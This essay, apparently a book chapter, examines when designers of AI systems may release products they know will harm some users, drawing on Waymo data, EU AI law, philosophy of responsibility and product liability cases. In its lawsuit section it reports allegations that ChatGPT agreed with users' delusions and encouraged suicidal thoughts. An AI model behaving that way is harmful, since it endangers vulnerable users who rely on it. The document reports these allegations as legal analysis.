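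The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower overall but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

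The result also depends on which humans and which roads the researchers choose. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its current cities get little snow, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. Analysts similarly cautioned that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

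A deeper objection is that an AI system may harm different people from those it saves. Waymo's figures show that the benefits vary by type of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
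| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but about half of Waymo's. (The figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.) None of these groups is worse off overall. But some of the people in Waymo's 182 crashes might not have been hurt if a human had been driving. Human drivers would be expected to have had 1,023 crashes. Perhaps all 182 would have happened anyway, and the cars prevented the other 841. Or perhaps all 182 were new, and the cars prevented all 1,023. The difference is 841 either way, so we can't tell from crash statistics which is closer to the truth.

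The usual reply is that nobody knows before a journey whether they will be harmed or saved. If the risk falls for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers alike, each of them has a reason to prefer the safer cars. I find this persuasive for Waymo's figures, but it would not work for the voice-controlled phone service that fails only for callers with a speech impairment. A designer who relies on comparing the system with people should therefore make the comparison separately for each group the system might treat differently.

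The comparison also comes too late for a first release. Waymo instead decides whether a new version is safe enough by using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

Weighing benefits against harms is the most flexible test, and sometimes the only one available, as when a translation app serves travellers who would otherwise have no interpreter. It is also the easiest to abuse, because the company estimates both the benefits and the harms, earns money if it releases the product, and may count many small conveniences as outweighing one serious injury. A sensible policy would combine the three tests by limiting the risk to any one person, comparing the system with the realistic alternative, and requiring further reductions in risk where they are cheap.

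### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires safety measures in the same order that engineers use. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be acceptable. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk, but the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it chose beforehand. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting in robotic surgery.

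These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

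Since 2 December 2026, a narrower rule in the Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them.

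Separate duties cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model. The law firm Steptoe (2026) confirms that the postponement did not affect these duties.

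Providers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists its commitments. A signatory must set criteria in advance for which systemic risks it would accept, assess the model against them, and decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use it. It must also report to the EU's AI Office before release, monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so one customer's lost database would normally fall outside the Code. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies only to models, not to the systems that companies build with them.

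The Act and the Code let the company that profits from a release decide much of what counts as acceptable risk. The company knows the system best, but it also has a reason to set lenient criteria. The Code tries to limit this conflict by dividing responsibility within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for owning risks, for support and monitoring, for oversight, and for assurance. This makes it harder for a product team to approve its own work unnoticed, though everyone still works for the same company.

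### After release, and deciding against it

A designer can limit the harm from a bad release by offering the system to a small share of users first. Suppose a system would get a million uses a day at full release and fails once in 10,000 uses. A release to 1 percent of users would lead to about 30,000 uses and three failures in three days. A full release would lead to about 300 failures in the same time.

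Monitoring after release works only if someone notices the failures. If an update doubles failures from 100 to 200 a day and customers report every one, the designer will see the change within a day. If customers report only one in a hundred, reports will rise from about one a day to two, and the designer may need two weeks to distinguish that from chance. By then customers will have had 2,800 failures. Designers should therefore check a random sample of outputs themselves, particularly when errors are as hard to notice as the Pentium's wrong numbers.

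The designer also needs a way to withdraw the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly restore the previous version if it kept a copy. Once it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so it should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing. Withdrawal can also cause harm. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a classifier may need weeks to return to its old procedures, so a responsible designer plans for this with the hospital in advance.

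Sometimes none of these measures makes the risk acceptable, and then the designer should not release the system. This is most likely when a failure would be severe and irreversible, when nobody can build an independent guard, and when the people at risk have not agreed to it. Waiting also causes harm, which in Waymo's case would have included hundreds of injury crashes. But Waymo's designers could not know that figure beforehand, and a company that expects similar benefits from its own product needs evidence for them. The company may also have options short of full release, such as keeping an agent in a test environment with copied data until its record justifies access to the live database.

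## Are designers to blame for a failure they knew would happen to someone?

A designer can test a system thoroughly, guard against its worst failures and still know that it will hurt somebody. Suppose a million people use a health chatbot, and one in 10,000 of them will come to harm by following a wrong answer. The company expects about 100 injuries but cannot say whose. When one of the injured people complains, the company may argue as follows:

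1. Some of the chatbot's failures were unavoidable.
2. Nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid.
3. So the company is not to blame for those failures.

### What could the designer have avoided?

Being unable to avoid a failure excuses someone only if they also could not have prevented it by an earlier choice. A driver who speeds through a village may be unable to stop when a child steps into the road, but we still blame her because she could have driven more slowly. The designer's earlier choice was to release the system. If a chatbot answers a million people, some wrong answers are certain, but nobody forced the company to release it. Once we count that choice, the failures of almost any commercial product were avoidable.

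The argument also wrongly assumes that because some failures were unavoidable, this one was. If a nurse can check 10,000 of the chatbot's answers, she can prevent any one of the 100 injuries by checking the answer that would cause it, though she can't prevent all of them. This supports the injured person's complaint only if the company could have told which answers needed checking. An answer recommending a dose far above the normal range would be an obvious one to check.

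So the company had a choice, but that doesn't mean it chose wrongly. Ladder makers know some customers will fall, and they could prevent every fall by not selling ladders. We don't usually blame them, because ladders are useful and a well-made one is about as safe as a ladder can be. A designer can defend a release in the same way, but only with the kind of evidence the pharmacy chain would need for its dosing chatbot.

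### The case for a responsibility gap

Moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, and some philosophers think that learning machines weaken both so much that it becomes unfair to blame the designer. The best-known version of this argument is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory.

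Matthias's main example is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lifts had adjusted their own settings since installation. It could not have removed all the errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. No human supervisor could follow 16 lifts on 90 floors in real time. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

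Matthias considers the reply that the manufacturer knew how often the lifts would go wrong. He writes that a figure such as "97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance" does not rule out an error, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That is right if the question is who could have prevented a particular wait, but a manufacturer needs such figures to decide whether to sell the lifts, or whether to add a rule that no one waits more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative, though that is hard to believe for lifts.

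Matthias's view is easier to accept in another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The programmer has set it to err toward false alarms rather than missed cancers. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold her responsible for a false alarm, and most people would agree. But she is not to blame because she made a sensible choice about which errors to accept, which she could do only because she had some control.

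In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers have two excuses. If they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, the programmers can neither predict nor control its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

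The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would then take the blame for a decision he did not control. We can't blame the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them.

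By Sparrow's distinction, a chatbot that generates a wrong dose from learned probabilities resembles the artillery shell, because the company knows roughly how often it gives wrong answers and accepts that when it releases the product. An agent that plans its own work for days is harder to classify. Where nobody can be held responsible for a weapon's actions, Sparrow argues that an army should not use it, because the army owes the people it kills someone who can answer for their deaths. By similar reasoning, a company that says nobody could be responsible for its product's failures has given an argument against releasing it.

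### Denying the gap, or living with it

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that AI leaves a gap in responsibility. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This is persuasive about blame, but an injured person may want an explanation, or money for treatment, more than a culprit. Someone may still owe them those things even if nobody deserves blame.

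Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks they can occur only when everyone has been careful. He describes an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle or a drone without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she should have tried to find and reduce the dangers. The same goes for an engineer who knows of a high risk and ignores it. Königs infers that gaps would not encourage carelessness, since careless people could still be blamed, punished or sued for damages.

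Königs also challenges people who believe in the responsibility gap to say which careful conduct a machine's autonomy excuses. If a carefully made conventional brake fails through bad luck, nobody is to blame for that either, so it is unclear what difference a machine's ability to learn makes. One possible answer is that carelessness is harder to prove with AI. Engineers agree on what careful brake design involves, but much less on how many tests a careful company would run on a chatbot, and the company holds most of the records. A careless company may therefore appear careful, which would weaken the incentives Königs relies on, even if he is right about who deserves blame.

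Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. Königs uses the word whenever a machine's autonomy leaves nobody to blame, whether or not anyone wants a culprit, while Champagne thinks the word already implies that something is wrong.

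Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong or fail someone whatever she does, and may suffer for years afterwards. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that burden. Critics answer that the hospital is still responsible for delegating the choice. Danaher replies that delegating can be a good decision even when every outcome is terrible, and that people should not be blamed so much for tragic choices.

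Danaher's argument does little to help the designer of the health chatbot. A right answer was available and would have harmed no one, so the wrong dose did not result from a conflict between two moral duties. Danaher also limits his claim to systems that we have good reason to consider reliable, and he acknowledges the danger that companies will use machines to disguise their own decisions. When delegation causes unexpected harm, he suggests compensating the victims from a social insurance fund, so someone would still pay despite the responsibility gap he welcomes.

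Another option is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a kind of "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Some makers of self-driving cars have made similar pledges about accidents, according to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. A pledge can create a duty to pay, but it is less clear that it can make someone deserve blame. If a general signs such a check and a robot then kills a prisoner through no fault of hers, punishing her looks like scapegoating. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, defends a more modest version, in which people volunteer to answer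 for the harm, before or after it happens, without volunteering for punishment.

Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that designers should take responsibility for their systems' failures even when they are not at fault, because they are morally entangled with what their systems do. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window would normally apologise and offer to pay, even if they had been watching as closely as anyone could. The parent would be wrong to refuse just because they were not at fault.

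### A hundred strangers or one named person

If a company knew that its chatbot would injure one particular user, Maria, and did nothing, most people would think much worse of it than of a company that knew its chatbot would injure about 100 of its million users, but not which ones. Yet what the second company knows can seem worse, because it means a hundred times as many injuries, and the victims are no less real because nobody yet knows their names.

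One reason is that the company could easily protect her by warning her or closing her account, and everyone else could go on using the chatbot. To protect 100 unidentified people, it has to change the system for everyone or withdraw it. Another reason is that Maria faces a certain injury and has nothing to gain, whereas each of the million users faces a 1 in 10,000 risk and may reasonably accept it for the sake of good advice.

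The legal scholar Kenneth Simons defends a distinction between statistical knowledge and knowledge about an individual. He discusses the builder of a large project who can predict from past projects that some workers will die. We do not normally say that the builder knowingly kills them. If we did, guilt would depend oddly on the size of the business. At an injury rate of 1 in 10,000 users, a company with a million users is practically certain to injure someone, while a company with 1,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of doing so. A thousand of these smaller companies would together injure as many people as the large one, yet only the large one would be guilty of knowingly injuring people.

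A company's size affects what it should do about the risk. Suppose a safety check costs $1 million to develop and halves the number of injuries. A large company that expects 100 injuries would prevent 50, at $20,000 each. A small company that expects 0.1 injuries would prevent 0.05, at $20 million each. The large company could be badly at fault for leaving out a precaution that the small one can reasonably skip.

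Designers also can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know who would be harmed if they never checked. Suppose a voice-controlled phone service fails only for callers with a particular speech impairment. If a cheap test would have revealed the problem, the designer could have known which group would suffer, and knew only the average failure rate because the testing was poor.

Even a small risk to people no one can identify in advance needs a justification. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. A hiring program is harder to justify to the applicants it wrongly rejects if all the savings go to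 employers.

### One vaccine, two ways of judging it

Moral philosophers have a more precise version of this dispute. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. They compare individuals' objections and do not add up small ones to outweigh a large one, but they disagree about when to compare them. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, on which we judge objections by each person's prospects beforehand. On the *ex post* view, we consider the complaints people will have once the harm has happened, even if we can't yet tell who they will be.

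Suppose a disease will kill one child in 1,000. A vaccine prevents it completely but causes a fatal reaction in one child in 100,000. If a government vaccinates a million children, it expects about ten of them to die from the vaccine. The chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000, so officials know they will cause deaths.

On the *ex ante* view, the government does nothing wrong by vaccinating, because vaccination cuts each child's risk of death by a factor of 100 and so no child can reasonably object beforehand. The *ex post* view gives much more weight to the ten children who die, but without the vaccine about 1,000 others would have had an equally strong complaint. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, so the government may vaccinate on this view too. Knowing the death rate therefore does not by itself prove wrongdoing on either view.

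The two views conflict if the disease never kills but gives every child a week of fever, and the vaccine against it kills one child in a million. At the American death rate of 2013, a 90-mile drive has roughly the same chance of ending in a death, and many parents would drive that far for a day at the beach. The *ex ante* view can therefore permit the vaccine. The *ex post* view forbids it, because one child's death is a far stronger complaint than any other child's fever. But the same reasoning would forbid a road that shortens a million journeys and leads to one fatal crash, and few people can accept that conclusion.

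The *ex ante* view has a different weakness. Suppose a blood test can identify the child whom the vaccine will kill. On this view, officials who run the test must not vaccinate her, because her prospects are terrible, but if they don't run it, they may vaccinate every child, including her, because every child's prospects look fine. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the *ex ante* view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. He proposes a version of the *ex post* view that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

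A system that diagnoses cancer where there are no doctors is like the vaccine against the deadly disease, and both views can support releasing it if it saves many more people than it harms. A chatbot that saves people a phone call to a pharmacist is more like the fever vaccine. Its designer knows that someone will eventually die of a wrong dose, and whether the designer may still release it depends on which view is right and how small each person's risk is.

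### Two careful designers, one death

Suppose two companies release driverless shuttles after the same tests and with the same safeguards. Each shuttle has a one in ten chance of killing someone in its first year, and only one of them does. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, because people will probably judge the companies very differently even though they made the same choice on the same evidence.

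Part of that difference makes sense, because a death is evidence of carelessness. Suppose that half of all such companies are careless, and that the chance of a fatal accident is 30 percent for a careless company and 10 percent for a careful one. A death then raises the chance that the company was careless from 50 to 75 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. But if the investigation finds that both companies were equally careful, or equally careless, the death gives no further reason to blame one more than the other.

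For a product that fails often, this kind of luck mostly disappears. If two equally careful companies each expect 100 injuries a year, both will probably see between 80 and 120. Chance then determines who gets hurt but has little effect on how people judge the companies.

The company whose shuttle killed someone still seems to owe something that the other company does not. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener explains this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener argues that he is *strictly answerable*, because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He owes the parents an account of what he did and why, even if it is as short as "I did my best, but I failed". If he drove carefully, that account also shows he does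 not deserve blame.

To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who promises to take the children to the beach and can't still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect the child remains after he fails. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment of his that he could defend or revise. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, but it fits how people react to the driver who shrugs, which Shoemaker's view has more trouble explaining.

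### Many engineers

The lorry has one driver, but hundreds of people may have worked on the shuttle. Kiener describes a car whose software speeds up whenever the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that both the engineer and the owner have to answer for the whole crash. On this view, each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it.

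He concludes that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little, since testers, interface designers and safety consultants may all have to answer too. That means nobody can be excused because their own contribution was tiny. But it could leave a grieving family with 50 people to question, each of whom knows about one component. In practice the company has to answer for its staff, and it is better placed to do so because it decided to release the product. Porter and colleagues treat companies as capable of moral responsibility, though they think this responsibility ultimately lies with the people inside them.

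Fewer people deserve blame for a failure than have a duty to answer for it. A tester who reported a fault and a manager who ignored the report both contributed to the release, but only the manager did anything wrong. Porter and colleagues add that a company should not give an engineer conflicting duties, such as meeting a fixed delivery date and making sure the product is safe. If an engineer with both duties cuts a test short to meet the date, much of the fault lies with whoever set the date.

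### What a careful designer still owes

Suppose the company that designed the health chatbot took all reasonable care. It tested the system properly, adopted every precaution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and had good evidence that the chatbot would prevent far more injuries than it caused. One of the 100 injured people asks what the company owes her.

The company does not deserve blame. It knew that someone would be hurt, but so did the officials in the vaccine case, and someone can know this and still act well.

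The company still has a duty to explain. Its engineers may be unable to say why the chatbot produced a particular wrong word, but Kiener's kind of answer does not require that. The company can tell her what error rate it found, which precautions it rejected and why it thought the risk was worth taking. Without that explanation, she cannot know whether the company was careful. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, likewise treats responsibility as partly a matter of answering to the people a system affects.

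The duty to repair is more controversial. Königs separates it from blame and doubts that only blameworthy people can justly be made to pay. The case for payment is that the company earned money by exposing her to a risk, and she alone bore the cost. The company could also plan for that cost because it knew the injury rate. If each injury costs $50,000, 100 injuries cost $5 million, or $5 per user. Some legal systems impose this kind of duty through strict liability.

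On the other side, she accepted the risk for her own benefit, and she might have been more likely to come to harm without the chatbot. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims like her should receive compensation. If the gamble was fair to her beforehand, it is hard to explain on that view why losing gives her a claim. Someone who thinks she clearly has a claim therefore has a reason to doubt that only prospects matter.

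Her claim to compensation is weaker if she chose the chatbot freely, understood the risk and paid nothing for it. It is strongest if she never used the chatbot herself, for instance if a clinic relied on it to choose her treatment and kept the savings. Even then, the designer need not be the one to pay. The money could come from the clinic, or from an insurance fund that every company making such chatbots pays into.

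## When does the law make the designer pay?

An injured person who sues the designer has to show that the designer took too little care, in a negligence case, or that the product was defective, in a product liability case. A failure that causes an injury is not enough by itself to make the designer pay.

### Negligence and the cost of a safeguard

The American judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge. It had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how much damage would follow, and how burdensome it was to keep someone on board. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

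B < P · L

- B is the cost of the precaution.
- P is the probability of the harm without it.
- L is the size of the loss.

If the precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should be the expected loss that it prevents.

Suppose people use an AI system ten million times a year and it fails once in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times. Most of these failures do no damage, but one in a hundred costs somebody $100,000, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. A $400,000 safeguard would prevent half of that harm, or $500,000, so a company that leaves it out is careless. A further safeguard costs $300,000 and would halve the remaining harm, saving only $250,000.

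| Safeguards | Company spends | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The $400,000 safeguard | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Both safeguards | $700,000 | $250,000 | $950,000 |

Under Hand's formula, the right choice is the row with the lowest total. In that row, five people a year still lose $100,000 each, and they get nothing under negligence law because the company did all that the law required. British safety law would require more, since $300,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $250,000.

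Victims of a careless company can also lose their cases. If the company leaves out the $400,000 safeguard and ten people suffer losses, each has to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented their own. But it would have stopped only half of the failures, and courts usually require a probability above 50 percent, so all ten could recover nothing. If the company kept the faulty outputs, an expert could run the safeguard on them to find out which it would have caught, so a company that keeps no records may do better in court.

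Judges and juries seldom put numbers into the formula. They ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, which is hard to determine when engineers disagree about how much testing is enough. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that this area of law is designed for either a tool under somebody's control or a person who answers for their own conduct, and that an AI agent is neither. They propose that courts treat the system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. The advantage is that an expert can identify a missing permission check even when nobody can explain a particular output. But a long list of safeguards is weak evidence of care unless someone has tested whether they work.

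### Defective products in American law

Strict liability for products spread through the United States after 1965, when the American Law Institute published section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under that section, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took all possible care. The injured person still has to prove the defect, and how strict the liability is depends on the kind of defect.

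A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The bottler has to pay even if its inspections were excellent. A *design defect* is present in every copy, and American courts have two main tests for it. Under the *risk-utility test*, they ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and often whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. This test is close to Hand's formula. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, they ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

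California uses both tests. Under a 1978 ruling, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The consumer-expectations test is available only if people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raine family argue, in a case over the death of their teenage son, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But people may have no settled idea of how often a chatbot should be wrong, and the company's advertising may have shaped whatever idea they have.

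Applying the risk-utility test usually involves looking for a safer design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that this search may not suit language models, because no specific piece of programming produces a specific output. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words. But an injured person doesn't need to find the faulty parameter. A customer of the pharmacy chain could propose a program that copies doses from the label, and the dispute would then be about how many useful answers would be lost.

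### Is a chatbot a product?

Companies can try to avoid both tests by arguing that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers are speech. The most important ruling so far came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbot characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

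This distinction could make it harder for someone who relied on a false answer to win a lawsuit. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a claim that the answer was wrong is weaker than a claim that the app had no check on doses. A Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI may test this. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

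No court has settled these questions. The Garcia case settled before any ruling on whether the design was defective, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not adopted a general duty or theory of defect for AI. Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', make up the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review. In separate cases over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google has argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In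 Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated complaints on 14 October. In the San Francisco cases, ChatGPT allegedly agreed with users' delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. If the families prove that this came from how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to behave, their success would not show how a court would treat a rare random error in an otherwise careful design.

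### Unavoidably unsafe products

American law has a special rule for products that nobody can yet make safe. Comment k to section 402A gives the example of the early rabies vaccine, which could have very serious side effects but protected people from almost certain death. Under this rule, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. Someone who suffers a side effect then has to prove negligence. Courts have used the rule mainly for drugs, vaccines and medical devices. California's Supreme Court extended it to all prescription drugs in 1988, while courts in many other states decide drug by drug.

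An AI designer could similarly argue that a language model that never made things up would answer too few questions to be useful. The argument is strongest for a system like the cancer classifier in a region without doctors, where the alternative is no diagnosis and the designers have done what they can to reduce errors.

The comment k argument is much weaker for the pharmacy chatbot. Comment k covers products that cannot be made safe "in the present state of human knowledge", and a program that copies doses from a label needs no new knowledge. Drugs also go through checks before use that most AI products do not. A regulator reviews trials of a new drug, and a doctor decides whether a patient should take it. A company can release a chatbot to millions of people without either step, so a court that extended comment k to chatbots would give designers the drug makers' protection without the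 checks that help justify it.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) settles much of what American courts are still arguing about. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. But a software update that substantially changes a product makes it a new one, so an old chatbot may come under the new rules.

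Software is a product under the directive, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on the system. The pharmacy chain would be liable for a defective chatbot sold under its brand. The designer of the underlying model would also be liable if the model was the defective part, and the customer could then claim the full amount from either. The model's designer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the chain's design or instructions. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

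Information is not a product under the directive, so there is some doubt about whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answers, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. In 2021 the court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held under the old directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's designer could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of mistake. A claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried the columnist's words, whereas the chatbot is software that generated the answer, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution".

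A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and a court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. The existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect. (Recital 31 limits what a warning can do for an otherwise defective product.)

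According to Recital 32, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, companies should still have to pay when a product causes harm after they built it to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour". This rejects the excuse that Matthias offered for the maker of lifts that learn. But recitals only guide courts in reading a directive and don't create duties, and the binding text still requires the injured person to prove a defect. The sentence also follows one about products that learn after release, whereas many language models keep the same parameters until the company updates them. Lawyers will probably dispute whether a surprising answer from such a model is behaviour that it "developed".

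### Proving a defect without understanding the model

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone injured by a health chatbot can't see the company's test results and couldn't explain the model even with full access to it. The directive deals with this difficulty in stages.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the company doesn't comply, if an obvious malfunction caused the injury, or if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule that required it to keep logs. These presumptions reduce a company's incentive to avoid keeping records.

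If the case is still too technical for her after the company discloses everything, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury, and the court presumes the rest. The directive lists machine learning as a kind of complexity that can justify this, and she doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that she faces excessive difficulty. The company can try to rebut each presumption, for example with evidence that the chatbot met a high standard of safety and that her illness had another cause.

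### Defects that nobody could discover

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defence, either by keeping rules they already have or by adding new ones for particular types of product.

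An English judgment from 2001 suggests that it would be no defence for a designer to say that no test could have revealed which answer would go wrong. In A v National Blood Authority, 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some of them at a time when no test could detect the virus in donated blood. The authority knew that some bags would carry the infection but could not tell which. The judge, applying the law that implemented the 1985 directive, held that the defence covers unknown risks but not known risks that cannot be found in a particular item.

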